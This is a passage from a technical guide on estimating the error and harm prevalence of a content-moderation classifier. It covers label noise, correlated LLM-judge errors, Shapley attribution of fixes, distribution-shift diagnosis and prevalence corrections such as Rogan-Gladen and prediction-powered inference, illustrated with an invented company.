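Labelling mistakes can bias the estimated prevalence even when labellers are equally accurate on harmful and harmless chats. Gruber and colleagues show that such mistakes cancel only when the two classes are the same size, and that the bias grows as the classes become less balanced. Labellers who get 5% of each class wrong would turn a prevalence of 20% into 23%, and a prevalence of 1% into the 5.9% calculated earlier. A classifier trained on their labels would be unbiased only if every kind of chat had a 50% chance of being harmful, in which case there would be nothing for it to learn. At a prevalence of 1%, the mistakes of labellers who miss 5% of harmful chats would cancel only if they wrongly marked about one harmless chat in 2,000 as harmful.

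### Labellers who adapt to the queue

These calculations assume that labellers make mistakes at the same rates in both samples. Experiments in psychology suggest that they may not, because people judge things differently when those things become rare.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. David Levari and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. People also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and innocuous research proposals as unethical when unethical ones became rare. Warning people about the effect or paying them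 to be consistent did not prevent it.

Wolfe and Levari later worked together on *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), which traced the difference to feedback. People who learned after each judgment whether they were right became more reluctant to report a rare target, while those who got no feedback became more willing to.

Labellers rarely find out immediately whether they were right. If the second pattern holds for them, they will apply a broader definition of harm to ordinary traffic than to an enriched queue, where borderline chats look mild beside blatant ones. The enriched test would then have too few "harmful" labels on borderline chats. Reweighting can't correct these labels, because it only changes how much each chat counts.

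How far these results transfer to moderation is uncertain. The research proposals are the closest match, because participants had to read a text and make a moral judgment. But none of the participants in these studies were moderators applying a detailed written policy, and such a policy should limit how far a labeller's idea of harm drifts. Drift should also matter little for blatant harm, although a labeller who expects to find nothing may still overlook a blatant threat in the middle of a long chat. The direction of the effect is a reasonable guess, but its size in a real moderation queue is unknown.

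The company can measure how much the mix of chats in a queue affects labels. It could add the same 400 borderline chats to two queues, one mostly harmless and the other with many harmful chats, and give the queues to different labellers. If labellers mark 60% of the borderline chats as harmful in the first queue and 50% in the second, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. Differences in strictness between labellers would widen that margin, so the company should use many labellers.

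### Mistakes that labels and models share

Label errors and model errors interact mainly when both occur on the same chat, because the wrong verdict then matches the wrong label and counts as an agreement. In the invented audit of 2,000 chats, about 178 verdicts and 98 labels were wrong, and both were wrong on 18 chats. If the two kinds of error were independent, both would be wrong on only about 9 chats.

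Suppose an LLM replaces the human labellers. It also gets 98 labels wrong, but 60 of these are on chats that the classifier gets wrong too. That leaves 118 disagreements in which the classifier is wrong and 38 in which the label is wrong, so the measured error falls from 12% to 7.8% even though the labels and the classifier are no more accurate than before.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three LLM judges with two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning, so one might expect its mistakes to differ from an LLM's. All five judges received the same 5,003 items, each pairing a text with a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels.

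On all seven sets of items with graded scales, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. For HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot replies, Jev and the LLM judges had an average agreement of 0.66 with each other but only 0.31 with the labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Noisy labels and shared strictness could produce this gap even if the judges don't misunderstand the same texts. Noise lowers every judge's agreement with the labels, and judges who are all strict tend to agree with each other. On a set of essays by language learners, for example, human raters gave level 4 or 5 to 36.3% of the items, while neither Jev nor any LLM judge gave those levels to more than 4.2%.

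To account for strictness, Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets, 84 in all, and counted how often the three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer. They compared this with how often each judge gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and human label.

| Decision model | LLM verdicts that repeat its confident errors | Expected if errors were independent |
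|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% (242 of 252) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% (218 of 252) | 47.9% |

Using a more expensive model from each LLM vendor barely helped with Jev's confident errors. These models repeated 94.8% of them, and 79.8% of the Decider's.

When every judge makes the same "error", the label may be wrong. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items the raters had disagreed about. The raters were unanimous on the other 10, so disagreement among them can't explain those errors, but 10 items is a small sample. The judges may also have lacked rating conventions that the human raters knew, because the judges' criteria were rewritten from the originals. The results therefore show clearly that the judges disagree with the labels on the same items, but less clearly that the judges are wrong on those items. A company that finds such items in its own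 data should add them to its expert audit.

The shared departures limit what a second judge can add. In a *cascade*, a cheap judge handles every item and passes those it is unsure of to a more expensive judge. The cascade can't correct the cheap judge's confident mistakes, because those items aren't passed on. It can beat the expensive judge only on items where the cheap judge is confidently right and the expensive one is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found few such items with Jev. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade with the cheaper LLMs beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. Pooling the judges' verdicts did not reliably beat the best judge either. But cascades often matched the best LLM judge at less than half its cost.

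### Panels with fewer opinions than members

The design effect for several chats from one user also applies to several judges of one item. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and nine are equivalent to about 1.6. Adding more judges with that correlation cannot raise the equivalent number above 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

Repeated runs of the same judge are an extreme case. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reports ten ratings per item from each of seven open-weight models. On a dataset where half the answers were correct, the correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. Ten ratings therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The models' own ratings of item difficulty explained little of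 this correlation.

Treating such ratings as independent can hide a judge's errors as well as make the margin of error too small. Analysts sometimes use repeated ratings to estimate a judge's error rates without human labels. They assume, as Dawid and Skene's method does, that ratings are independent among items with the same correct verdict. Suppose a judge rates each answer ten times, passes 20% of incorrect answers and always repeats its first verdict. One incorrect answer in five will then get ten passes, compared with about one in ten million if the ratings were independent. The statistical model therefore classifies these answers as correct and estimates that the judge's error rates are close to zero.

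The model that assumed independence also underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates on the real ratings. It did so in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, with a median shortfall of 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the rate of wrong passes contained the rate calculated from human labels.

A *beta-binomial* model drops the assumption and gives each item its own probability of a pass, drawn from a distribution whose average depends on whether the answer is correct. An extra parameter, ρ, controls how much these probabilities vary among items. Fitting this model takes at least five ratings per item, compared with three for the simpler model. On the balanced dataset, its intervals for the rate of wrong passes contained the human-label figure in 90% of cases. But the intervals averaged 53 points wide, compared with 4 for the simpler model, so they often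 ruled out little.

The correction is weakest when a judge's repeated ratings of the same item are most alike. If a judge almost always repeats its rating, the ratings contain hardly any information about whether it is consistently right or consistently wrong. In a simulation with ten ratings per item, a correlation of 0.9 between ratings and error rates that summed to 25%, the beta-binomial estimate of that sum averaged about 6%. Four of the seven real judges had correlations above 0.8 on the balanced dataset with the standard prompt.

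Different models are less repetitive, but they can still share training data and blind spots. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, represent these links directly. An *Ising model*, which comes from the physics of magnets, makes the probability of a set of votes proportional to

exp(Σ *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σ *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ)

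where *J*ⱼ is 1 if judge *j* flags the item and 0 otherwise. The number *h*ⱼ represents that judge's own tendency to flag, and *W*ⱼₖ, counted once for each pair, is positive if judges *j* and *k* tend to flag together. Both can differ between harmful and harmless items. Setting every *W* to zero gives the usual independence assumption.

If judges' votes depend on one another in the same way for harmful and harmless items, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but estimates of its weights and threshold have to account for that dependence. If the dependence differs between harmful and harmless items, the best rule also depends on which judges vote together.

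Counting votes can fail when judges make the same errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 judges tend to vote the same way on harmful chats. About 95 flag 80% of these chats, but only about 5 flag the other 20%. On harmless chats they vote independently, and about 30 flag each one. A typical judge is right on 77% of harmful chats and 70% of harmless ones. A rule that assumes independence treats 5 flags as overwhelming evidence that a chat is harmless, so it misses a fifth of the harmful chats, and adding judges won't help. But harmless chats almost never get as few as 5 flags, so a rule that accounted for the pattern would treat a near-unanimous "harmless" vote as a sign of harm.

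Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even when every judge is better than chance, the independence-based rule makes a fixed share of errors, however many judges are added. Correcting these errors depends on the judges behaving differently on the two kinds of chat. If they also voted as a block on harmless chats, a block of wrong votes would look the same as a block of right ones.

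They tested the method with ten LLM judges and fitted each model without using the correct labels:

| Task | Weighted majority vote | Ising, same links for both classes | Ising, different links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Whether a summary is accurate | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The gains over voting are large and appear on all three tasks. However, the comparison is with voting rules, so it doesn't show whether the panel beats its best member, the harder test in Rao and Callison-Burch's study. The toxicity data also deliberately included many contested comments. For half of the comments, between a quarter and three-quarters of annotators had chosen "toxic", so the low accuracies partly reflect fragile labels. Ten judges form 45 pairs, and a company with only a few hundred items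 may not be able to estimate the link within each pair well.

A *latent-factor model* needs fewer links. It assumes that some unrecorded property of an item, such as slang, pushes several judges in the same direction, and that the judges err independently once that property is accounted for. *From Many Voices to One* presents CARE, a method of this kind that tries to separate the true quality of an answer from influences such as its length. In the best case, CARE reduced the error of the combined scores by 25.15%. Such a method also has to determine which common factor is quality. If every judge prefers confident-sounding answers, the method could easily treat confidence as quality. The most direct check would be a small set of careful human labels.

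### Contested items and the cases left to the classifier

Many companies have people decide the items a classifier is least confident about, then report the classifier's accuracy on the rest. If the items sent to people also had the least reliable labels, the reported accuracy will rise even if the classifier makes real mistakes just as often on the remaining items.

Suppose a perfect classifier always gives the verdict most people would give, and testers compare it with the majority vote of five randomly chosen people. The five will produce the wrong majority about 1% of the time on a comment where the public splits 90 to 10, and 32% of the time on one where it splits 60 to 40. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds, the classifier would score 84%. If all the 60–40 comments went to human reviewers instead, its score on the remaining comments would be 99%.

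In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments. Five people had judged whether each comment was cyberbullying and, if so, whether it was mild, moderate or severe. All five chose the same level for only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers trained a classifier to predict severity and tried different ways of choosing which comments to send to people. One used only the classifier's confidence. Another also used the annotators' actual disagreement, which a company wouldn't know before collecting their votes.

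| Share of comments sent to people | Accuracy on the rest, chosen by confidence | Accuracy on the rest, chosen by confidence and disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77.0% | 77.2% |
| 50% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

Bisharat and colleagues warn that part of the 3-point gain in the second row comes from removing the comments with the most fragile majority labels, which left an easier test. The gain is therefore weaker evidence for measuring disagreement than it appears. At 30%, the more realistic workload, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

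Routing by confidence alone probably caused little of this distortion here, because the classifier's uncertainty barely detected contested comments, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The distortion could be greater for a classifier whose uncertainty follows human disagreement more closely, as it did for the two specialist toxicity models in Yadav's comparison. Before any routing, Bisharat and colleagues had also left 1,757 comments out of this test because no severity level had the most votes, so all the accuracies apply to a somewhat easier set than the original.

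A company can check for the effect by reporting accuracy separately for comments on which its labellers split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. If routing raises overall accuracy but leaves accuracy within each group unchanged, the improvement comes from the changed mix of comments.

Contested items also affect scores that compare a classifier's probabilities with the spread of human opinion. Bisharat and colleagues used the *Brier score*, which here is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and observed shares for each severity level. A perfect match scores zero. But even a classifier that knew exactly how the whole population would vote could not match the votes of five people every time. If *q*ₖ is the population's share for level *k* and *n* people vote, its expected score is

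(1 − Σ *q*ₖ²) ÷ *n*

For a comment that splits 60 to 40, this floor on the Brier score is 0.48 ÷ 5, or 0.096. Bisharat and colleagues put its average over the Instagram comments at 0.069. This doesn't mean that 6.9% of verdicts must be wrong.

The true floor is probably higher than the calculated one, because the calculation uses the observed votes, which understate disagreement here as they do for the ambiguity floor. With five votes, the formula gives about four-fifths of the correct value, so the floor should be roughly 0.086.

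The classifier trained on majority labels scored 0.294. Adjusting its overconfident probabilities with a single number, without retraining, reduced this to 0.182. A classifier of the same design, trained on how the annotators' votes split and then adjusted more fully, scored 0.137. At least half of that score comes from having only five votes per comment. With 20 votes, this floor would fall to about 0.02 and the score to about 0.07, even though the classifier's predictions would be the same.

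## Assigning shares when several fixes overlap

The invented company could try to improve its classifier by correcting the training labels, matching the training sample to real traffic, or switching to a stronger model. If it does all three and the error falls from 8.9% to 4.9%, it still has to work out how much each fix contributed. The sources of error affect one another, so the gain from each fix depends on which other fixes are already in place. The company can measure this by training one classifier for each combination of fixes.

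### The intervention table

Three fixes, each made or not made, give eight combinations. These results are invented, and the stronger model is a different one from the earlier example:

| Fixes made | True error | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | |
| Labels | 7.9% | 1.0 |
| Sample | 7.4% | 1.5 |
| Model | 8.4% | 0.5 |
| Labels and sample | 6.4% | 2.5 |
| Labels and model | 6.4% | 2.5 |
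| Sample and model | 6.9% | 2.0 |
| All three | 4.9% | 4.0 |

Correcting the labels lowers the error rate by 1.0 point if the company does it first and by 2.0 points (from 6.9% to 4.9%) if it does it last. The stronger model gains more from clean labels, perhaps because it had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes more closely.

The company should train all eight versions on the same number of chats and set their thresholds by the same rule. Otherwise the table would include gains from extra data or a better threshold in a fix's share.

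The versions also need the same audited test set. So far the experts have read only 640 of the 2,000 test chats, and the new versions will change some verdicts on the rest. To compare the versions, the experts only need to read the chats on which the versions disagree, because a chat that gets the same verdict from all eight adds the same amount to each version's error rate. To estimate the error rates, they also need to read a random sample of the other chats.

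Without an audit, wrong test labels would distort the table. If 5% of the test labels were wrong at random, every difference would shrink by a tenth, and the total gain would look like 3.6 points instead of 4.0. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) found a similar effect in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, where adding noise to the validation set pushed estimates of the value of individual training examples towards zero. If the test labels also marked questions about medicine doses as harmful, correcting the training labels could appear to make the classifier worse.

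### Averaging over the orders

There are six orders in which the company could make the three fixes. Each order divides the 4.0 points differently:

| Order | Labels | Sample | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, sample, model | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Labels, model, sample | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sample, labels, model | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sample, model, labels | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Model, labels, sample | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
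| Model, sample, labels | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The average over all orders is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of players who cooperate. For *n* fixes, the share of fix *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [v(S with *i*) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of the other fixes, |S| is the number of fixes in the set and v is the reduction in error. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the fixes in S come before *i*. For labels, the sum is ⅓ × 1.0 + ⅙ × 1.0 + ⅙ × 2.0 + ⅓ × 2.0 = 1.5 points.

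The shares always add up to the total gain, but they don't show how much of it comes from combining fixes. Fixing the labels alone gains 1.0 point and using the stronger model alone gains 0.5, but doing both gains 2.5, so their *interaction* is 1.0 point. The other two pairs have no interaction, and combining all three fixes produces no further interaction. The Shapley value gives half of the interaction to labels and half to the model. A company that saw only the shares might buy only the stronger model, expecting to gain 1.0 point, and gain 0.5.

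Reporting the interaction next to the shares avoids this. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) does so for a search agent improved by reinforcement learning. It divides the agent's work into four roles, assigns each role to either the trained agent or its earlier version, and runs all 16 combinations. It reports what each role gains alone and what it gains only in combination with others.

### What a share depends on

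The three shares cover 4.0 of the 8.9 points. The remaining 4.9 are unassigned because none of the fixes removed them, but the table doesn't show that they are irreducible. Some of that error may come from missing context or too few training chats, and a fourth fix might reduce it.

The gain from a fix also depends on the starting point. If the company already used the stronger model, correcting the labels would immediately gain 2.0 points. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) reports that changing the default model in an agent system changed the Shapley values but largely preserved the ranking of the models under test.

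An effect can even change direction from one model to another. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five LLM agent components on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several texts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding self-reflection to an agent that could use tools lowered its score by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the score by the same amount.

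Each fix's share of the gain also depends on the metric. Suppose the 20 verdicts that clean labels correct are all missed harmful chats, and the 30 that the better sample corrects are all false alarms. Clean labels then gain 1.0 point on the test set and the better sample gains 1.5, but after reweighting to match traffic, the gains are 0.05 and 1.9 points.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, argue that a share has no meaning until we specify the metric, the intervention and the weighting of the combinations. When they removed LLM agents from a team with a coordinator, the measured importance was concentrated in a few roles. When they instead changed the model behind the agents, it was spread much more evenly. Likewise, "the contribution of the model" means the contribution of replacing one particular model with another.

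Fixes can also be partial. If the 500 training chats that experts reread are typical, about 180 of the 3,600 training labels are wrong, and 108 of those are on the roughly 144 chats about medicine doses. Relabelling only these chats would remove 60% of the wrong labels and probably bring more than 60% of the gain from relabelling everything, since systematic mistakes do more damage than random ones. To measure the gain, the company has to train a classifier on the partly corrected labels, because it can't work the gain out as a fraction of the 1.5-point share. If it also plans to use the stronger model, it has to train that model on the same labels.

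### Noise in the table

Retraining with new seeds would change every number in the table. Suppose a version's error varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With one run per combination, the standard error is 0.30 points for the labels' share and 0.57 for the interaction, averaged with and without the sample fix. The labels' share of 1.5 points would then be clearly above zero, but the interaction of 1.0 would not. Five runs per combination, 40 in total, would cut the standard errors to 0.13 and 0.25. *llmSHAP* (2025), which attributes an LLM's output to parts of its prompt, also recommends repeating each combination to make the attribution more stable.

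Liu's results show how misleading a single run can be. The drop with the smaller model was 0.072 in one run but averaged 0.040 over ten. The agent with tools alone had the best score in the first run, 0.284, but its average was 0.233. The highest of 32 noisy scores probably leads partly because of luck.

The choice of test chats also adds noise, and pairing the results by chat again reduces it. Suppose correcting the labels fixes 60 wrong verdicts but introduces 40 new errors. The net gain of 20 chats, or 1.0 point, has a standard error of 0.50 points. If the company had tested the two versions on separate sets of 2,000 chats, the standard error would have been 0.88 points.

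A bootstrap can include both kinds of noise:

1. Draw 2,000 test chats at random, with replacement, and keep all the versions' verdicts on each chat together. If users contributed several chats each, draw users instead.
2. For each combination, draw from its training runs with replacement, as many as there were.
3. Recalculate the eight errors, the shares and the interaction.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity is its interval.

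With five runs per combination, the bootstrap underestimates the seed noise by about a tenth, so the intervals will be slightly too narrow.

### When eight retrainings cost too much

If the company has already decided on an order, it needs only four versions, the original and one after each step. The gains are exact for that order but may not hold for others.

Another option is to train five versions: one with no fixes, one with each fix alone, and one with all three. The separate gains add up to 3.0 points and the combined gain is 4.0, so some of the fixes must interact, but the company can't tell which. Even if it assumes no fix ever does harm, the Shapley share for labels could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.2 points. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) derives similar bounds for economic models in which some combinations can't be run, and some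 of its bounds are also wide.

The company could instead start with all three fixes and leave out one at a time. Leaving out labels reduces the gain by 2.0 points, and leaving out either of the others reduces it by 1.5. These losses add up to 5.0 points, more than the total gain, because this method counts the interaction twice. It is still useful for finding a fix that the others depend on. Lu and colleagues found that it was as good at identifying the most important agents as methods that test many combinations, and used between a half and a twelfth of the resources.

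Statisticians also use *fractional designs*, which test only a chosen subset of the combinations. If the company tested only the three single fixes and all three together, it would estimate each fix's effect by taking the average gain of the two versions that include it and subtracting the average gain of the two that don't. For the sample, this gives (1.5 + 4.0) ÷ 2 − (1.0 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 2.0 points instead of 1.5. The design can't separate the effect of the sample from the interaction between labels and model.

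With four fixes, a design that tests half of the possible combinations can estimate each fix's separate effect without mixing it with interactions between pairs of fixes. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses such a design, with eight of the 16 combinations. The researchers also added the combination they expected to be best, because the design had left it out.

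Asking an LLM to predict the missing results takes little compute but is unreliable. Lu and colleagues had LLM judges estimate how a team would perform without certain agents. On PlanCraft, a planning test based on the game Minecraft, 30% to 52% of the predictions were wrong, mostly because they forecast success where the team had failed.

### Dividing a drop in performance between parts of a data shift

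An intervention table shows what fixes achieve. Researchers have also developed ways to explain, without retraining, why a classifier does worse on new data than on its training data.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) attributes a model's drop in performance in a new setting to parts of the process that produced the data, such as the ages of hospital patients and the relationship between age and vital signs. For each combination of parts, the method reweights the original examples so that only those parts match the new setting, then estimates the model's performance. The weights come from classifiers trained to tell the two settings apart. The method then uses the Shapley value to divide the total drop among the parts.

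This requires knowing what causes what. A classifier's error may change because harm has become rarer while harmful chats look the same as before, or because users now discuss different topics while each topic is as harmful as before. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two such explanations produce the same change in performance but require different attributions. It generally isn't possible to tell from the data alone which is right. The first explanation applies to the company's enriched test because the company deliberately included more harmful chats.

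They tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained in the Midwestern United States and applied in the South. To plant a known cause of error, they removed some older patients from the training data. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Training on additional older patients then reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. The method found the planted shift and the matching fix worked, but the two percentages measure different things, so their closeness doesn't precisely confirm the attribution. There was no known answer for checking the other 70% of the attribution.

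Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use a simpler division that doesn't need a full causal account. They compare the two settings on inputs that are common in both, and split the drop into three terms:

| Cause of the drop | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Familiar but difficult cases are more common | Reweight the existing training data |
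| The same inputs now have different outcomes | Add missing information or collect new labels |
| Some inputs were rare or absent in training | Collect examples of them |

The method was tested on models that predict from US census data whether someone has a job. One model, trained in West Virginia without information about education, was 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop in accuracy to people with the same inputs having different outcomes in the two states, and adding education raised accuracy to 70%. A second model, trained only on people aged 25 or under, was 66% accurate on the general population. The method attributed this drop to unfamiliar inputs, and training on all ages raised accuracy to 73%. A third model's training data included all ages but too many young people, and reweighting the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The suggested fix worked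 in all three cases, but the results don't show that the other fixes would have failed.

For a harm classifier, the second term is hard to interpret because it could come from labellers applying a stricter standard to new chats or from a real change in what users mean by the same words. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating labels from sampling. It uses brain scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis from four hospitals, on which seven annotators outlined the damaged areas.

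| What changed between training and test | Attributed to annotation | Attributed to the scans |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Hospital | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

The method assigns the larger share to the expected cause each time, but the spreads are wider than the averages, so it may get an individual case wrong. The researchers say they still need to test it on synthetic data with known answers.

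Later work has focused on making the estimates more reliable. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, combine reweighting with regression, so an estimate stays correct if, for each part, either the weights or the regression is right. In their simulations, the errors were much larger when both were wrong. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, found that intervals from the usual simple estimates didn't reach their stated 90% coverage as the data grew, but corrected ones did. Their method needs no causal graph, but its top-level split changes the parts of the data in a fixed order, which can affect the result.

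*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an intervention table. It separates changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data, then estimates how much repairing the faults would help. Separating the two generally improved the estimates, though the experiments used simulated faults.

None of these methods can reweight kinds of chat that are missing from the original data. An overall drop can also hide a much larger drop in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers tests for finding such groups.

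### Objections to Shapley shares

Critics of the Shapley value have mostly attacked a different use, explaining a model's prediction by dividing it among input features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the underlying game doesn't match what people want from an explanation, except in narrow settings where the result has a clear meaning. An intervention table is arguably one of those settings, because each share is an average of measured gains. But the objection still holds for anyone who uses the shares to choose a first fix. That choice depends on how much each fix gains on its own, and the stronger model gains the least, at 0.5 points.

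*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that features irrelevant to a prediction can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem partly to counting sets of features that should be excluded. The objection is weaker for an intervention table, because every combination in the table is a classifier that the company has trained and tested. A fix that changes nothing in any combination gets a share of zero, apart from noise.

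Some combinations may still be irrelevant to the decision. If the company would never pay for a stronger model before correcting its labels, it can average over only the three orders in which the labels come before the model. The labels then get 1.0 point, the sample 1.5 and the model 1.5, which reverses the ranking of the labels and the model.

How the company lists its fixes also affects the shares. Suppose it counts correcting the labels on dose questions and correcting all other labels as two fixes, and the stronger model gains the extra 1.0 point only when both are done. The Shapley value then divides that point among the model and the two label fixes. The model's share falls from 1.0 to 0.83 points and the label fixes together get 1.67, although the eight original results are the same. *Owen values*, which Lu and colleagues describe as a version of the Shapley value for grouped players,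 can prevent this by dividing the gain between groups first and then within each group. The company should still decide what belongs in each group before it sees the results.

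## Correcting a reported rate and choosing the next labels to buy

Even with all three fixes, the invented company's classifier would be wrong on 4.9% of the test chats, and the company may need figures about its traffic before it makes any of the fixes. Suppose it wants to know what share of its chats are harmful. With the higher threshold, its current classifier flags 5.7% of chats, although only 1% are harmful. The company can use human labels to correct the 5.7%, but some corrections give a less precise estimate than the same labels would give without the classifier.

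### Working back from the flagged rate

Let θ be the prevalence of harm and *p* the share of chats that the classifier flags. The flagged chats are the harmful ones it catches plus its false alarms:

*p* = θ × recall + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

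The audited test put recall at 75.6% and specificity at 95%, so the corrected prevalence is 0.0071 ÷ 0.706, or 1.0%.

That estimate is sensitive to small errors in specificity because it comes from subtracting a false-alarm rate of about 5% from a flagged rate of 5.7%. The corrected prevalence is 0.3% if specificity is 94.5% and 1.7% if it is 95.5%. At 94%, the formula gives a negative prevalence. With only 1,600 harmless chats in the test, the standard error of the specificity is about half a point.

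The raw rate can also look more accurate than it is. With these error rates, missed harmful chats and false alarms cancel out when 17% of chats are harmful. The enriched test is close to that point, with 20% of chats harmful, so the classifier flags a similar share, 19.1%. A company that compared only those two numbers might wrongly decide that it could report the raw rate for its traffic too.

An interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in recall and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from epidemiology to LLM judges. With *n* unlabelled items, and *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ harmful labelled ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

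[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + θ² × recall(1 − recall)/*m*₁] ÷ *J*²

Here *J* is Youden's index, recall + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless chats equally often. The formula divides by *J*², so a poor classifier greatly magnifies every other uncertainty.

If the company runs its classifier on 100,000 chats, the standard error is 0.77 percentage points, and 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 2.4%. An interval that included only the sampling error from the 100,000 chats would run from 0.8% to 1.2%.

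Even the wider interval depends on the test labels being right. If 8 of the 80 false alarms on the test were harmful chats that everyone had misread, the corrected prevalence would be 1.7%.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 200 labelled items, 1,000 unlabelled ones, and a judge with 90% recall and 70% specificity. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes as the ground truth, the corrected intervals also had good coverage, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

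They also propose labelling a pilot of about ten items from each class, then using the rough error rates it gives to decide how many more of each to label. For the invented company, their rule suggests about 7.5 harmless chats for each harmful one. But the rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, and minimising the variance formula directly gives about 50 to 1. With 2,000 labels, the standard error would fall only from 0.77 points to 0.74 with their rule, or to 0.70 with direct minimisation.

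### Adding the average human-machine difference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) needs no estimate of recall or specificity. Suppose experts label 2,000 chats drawn at random from the traffic, instead of the enriched test. On average, 20 are harmful and the classifier flags 114, so the human rate is 4.7 points below the machine rate. The company adds that difference to the machine rate on all its traffic:

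estimate = mean machine score on all traffic + mean (human − machine) on the labelled sample

This gives 5.7% − 4.7%, or 1.0%. The estimate is unbiased however poor the classifier is, because the classifier's average on a random sample equals its average on the traffic, apart from chance, so the two cancel and leave the human average. The same formula works for scores on any scale.

Plain PPI is unbiased, but its estimate here has about five times the variance of a simple average of the 2,000 human labels. With unlimited unlabelled traffic, the PPI estimate's variance is the variance of the human-minus-machine difference divided by the number of labelled chats. Humans labelled only 1% of chats as 1 rather than 0, but human and machine disagree on 5.2%. The variance of the difference is 0.0497, while the variance of the human labels is 0.0099.

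The tuned form, often called PPI++, multiplies the machine scores by a number λ:

estimate = human mean on the sample + λ × (machine mean on all traffic − machine mean on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the machine's flags. Suppose the sample contains ten more flagged chats than expected. Since 13.2% of flagged chats are harmful, compared with 0.3% of the others, the sample probably contains about 1.3 more harmful chats than expected. The best correction subtracts 1.3, which means a λ of 0.13. Plain PPI does so badly because it overcorrects by subtracting all ten.

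With the best λ and unlimited traffic, the variance of the corrected rate is 1 − ρ² times the variance from human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and machine verdicts. For the company's traffic, ρ² is 0.09, so the classifier's verdicts reduce the variance by only about 9%, which makes the 2,000 human labels as informative as about 2,200.

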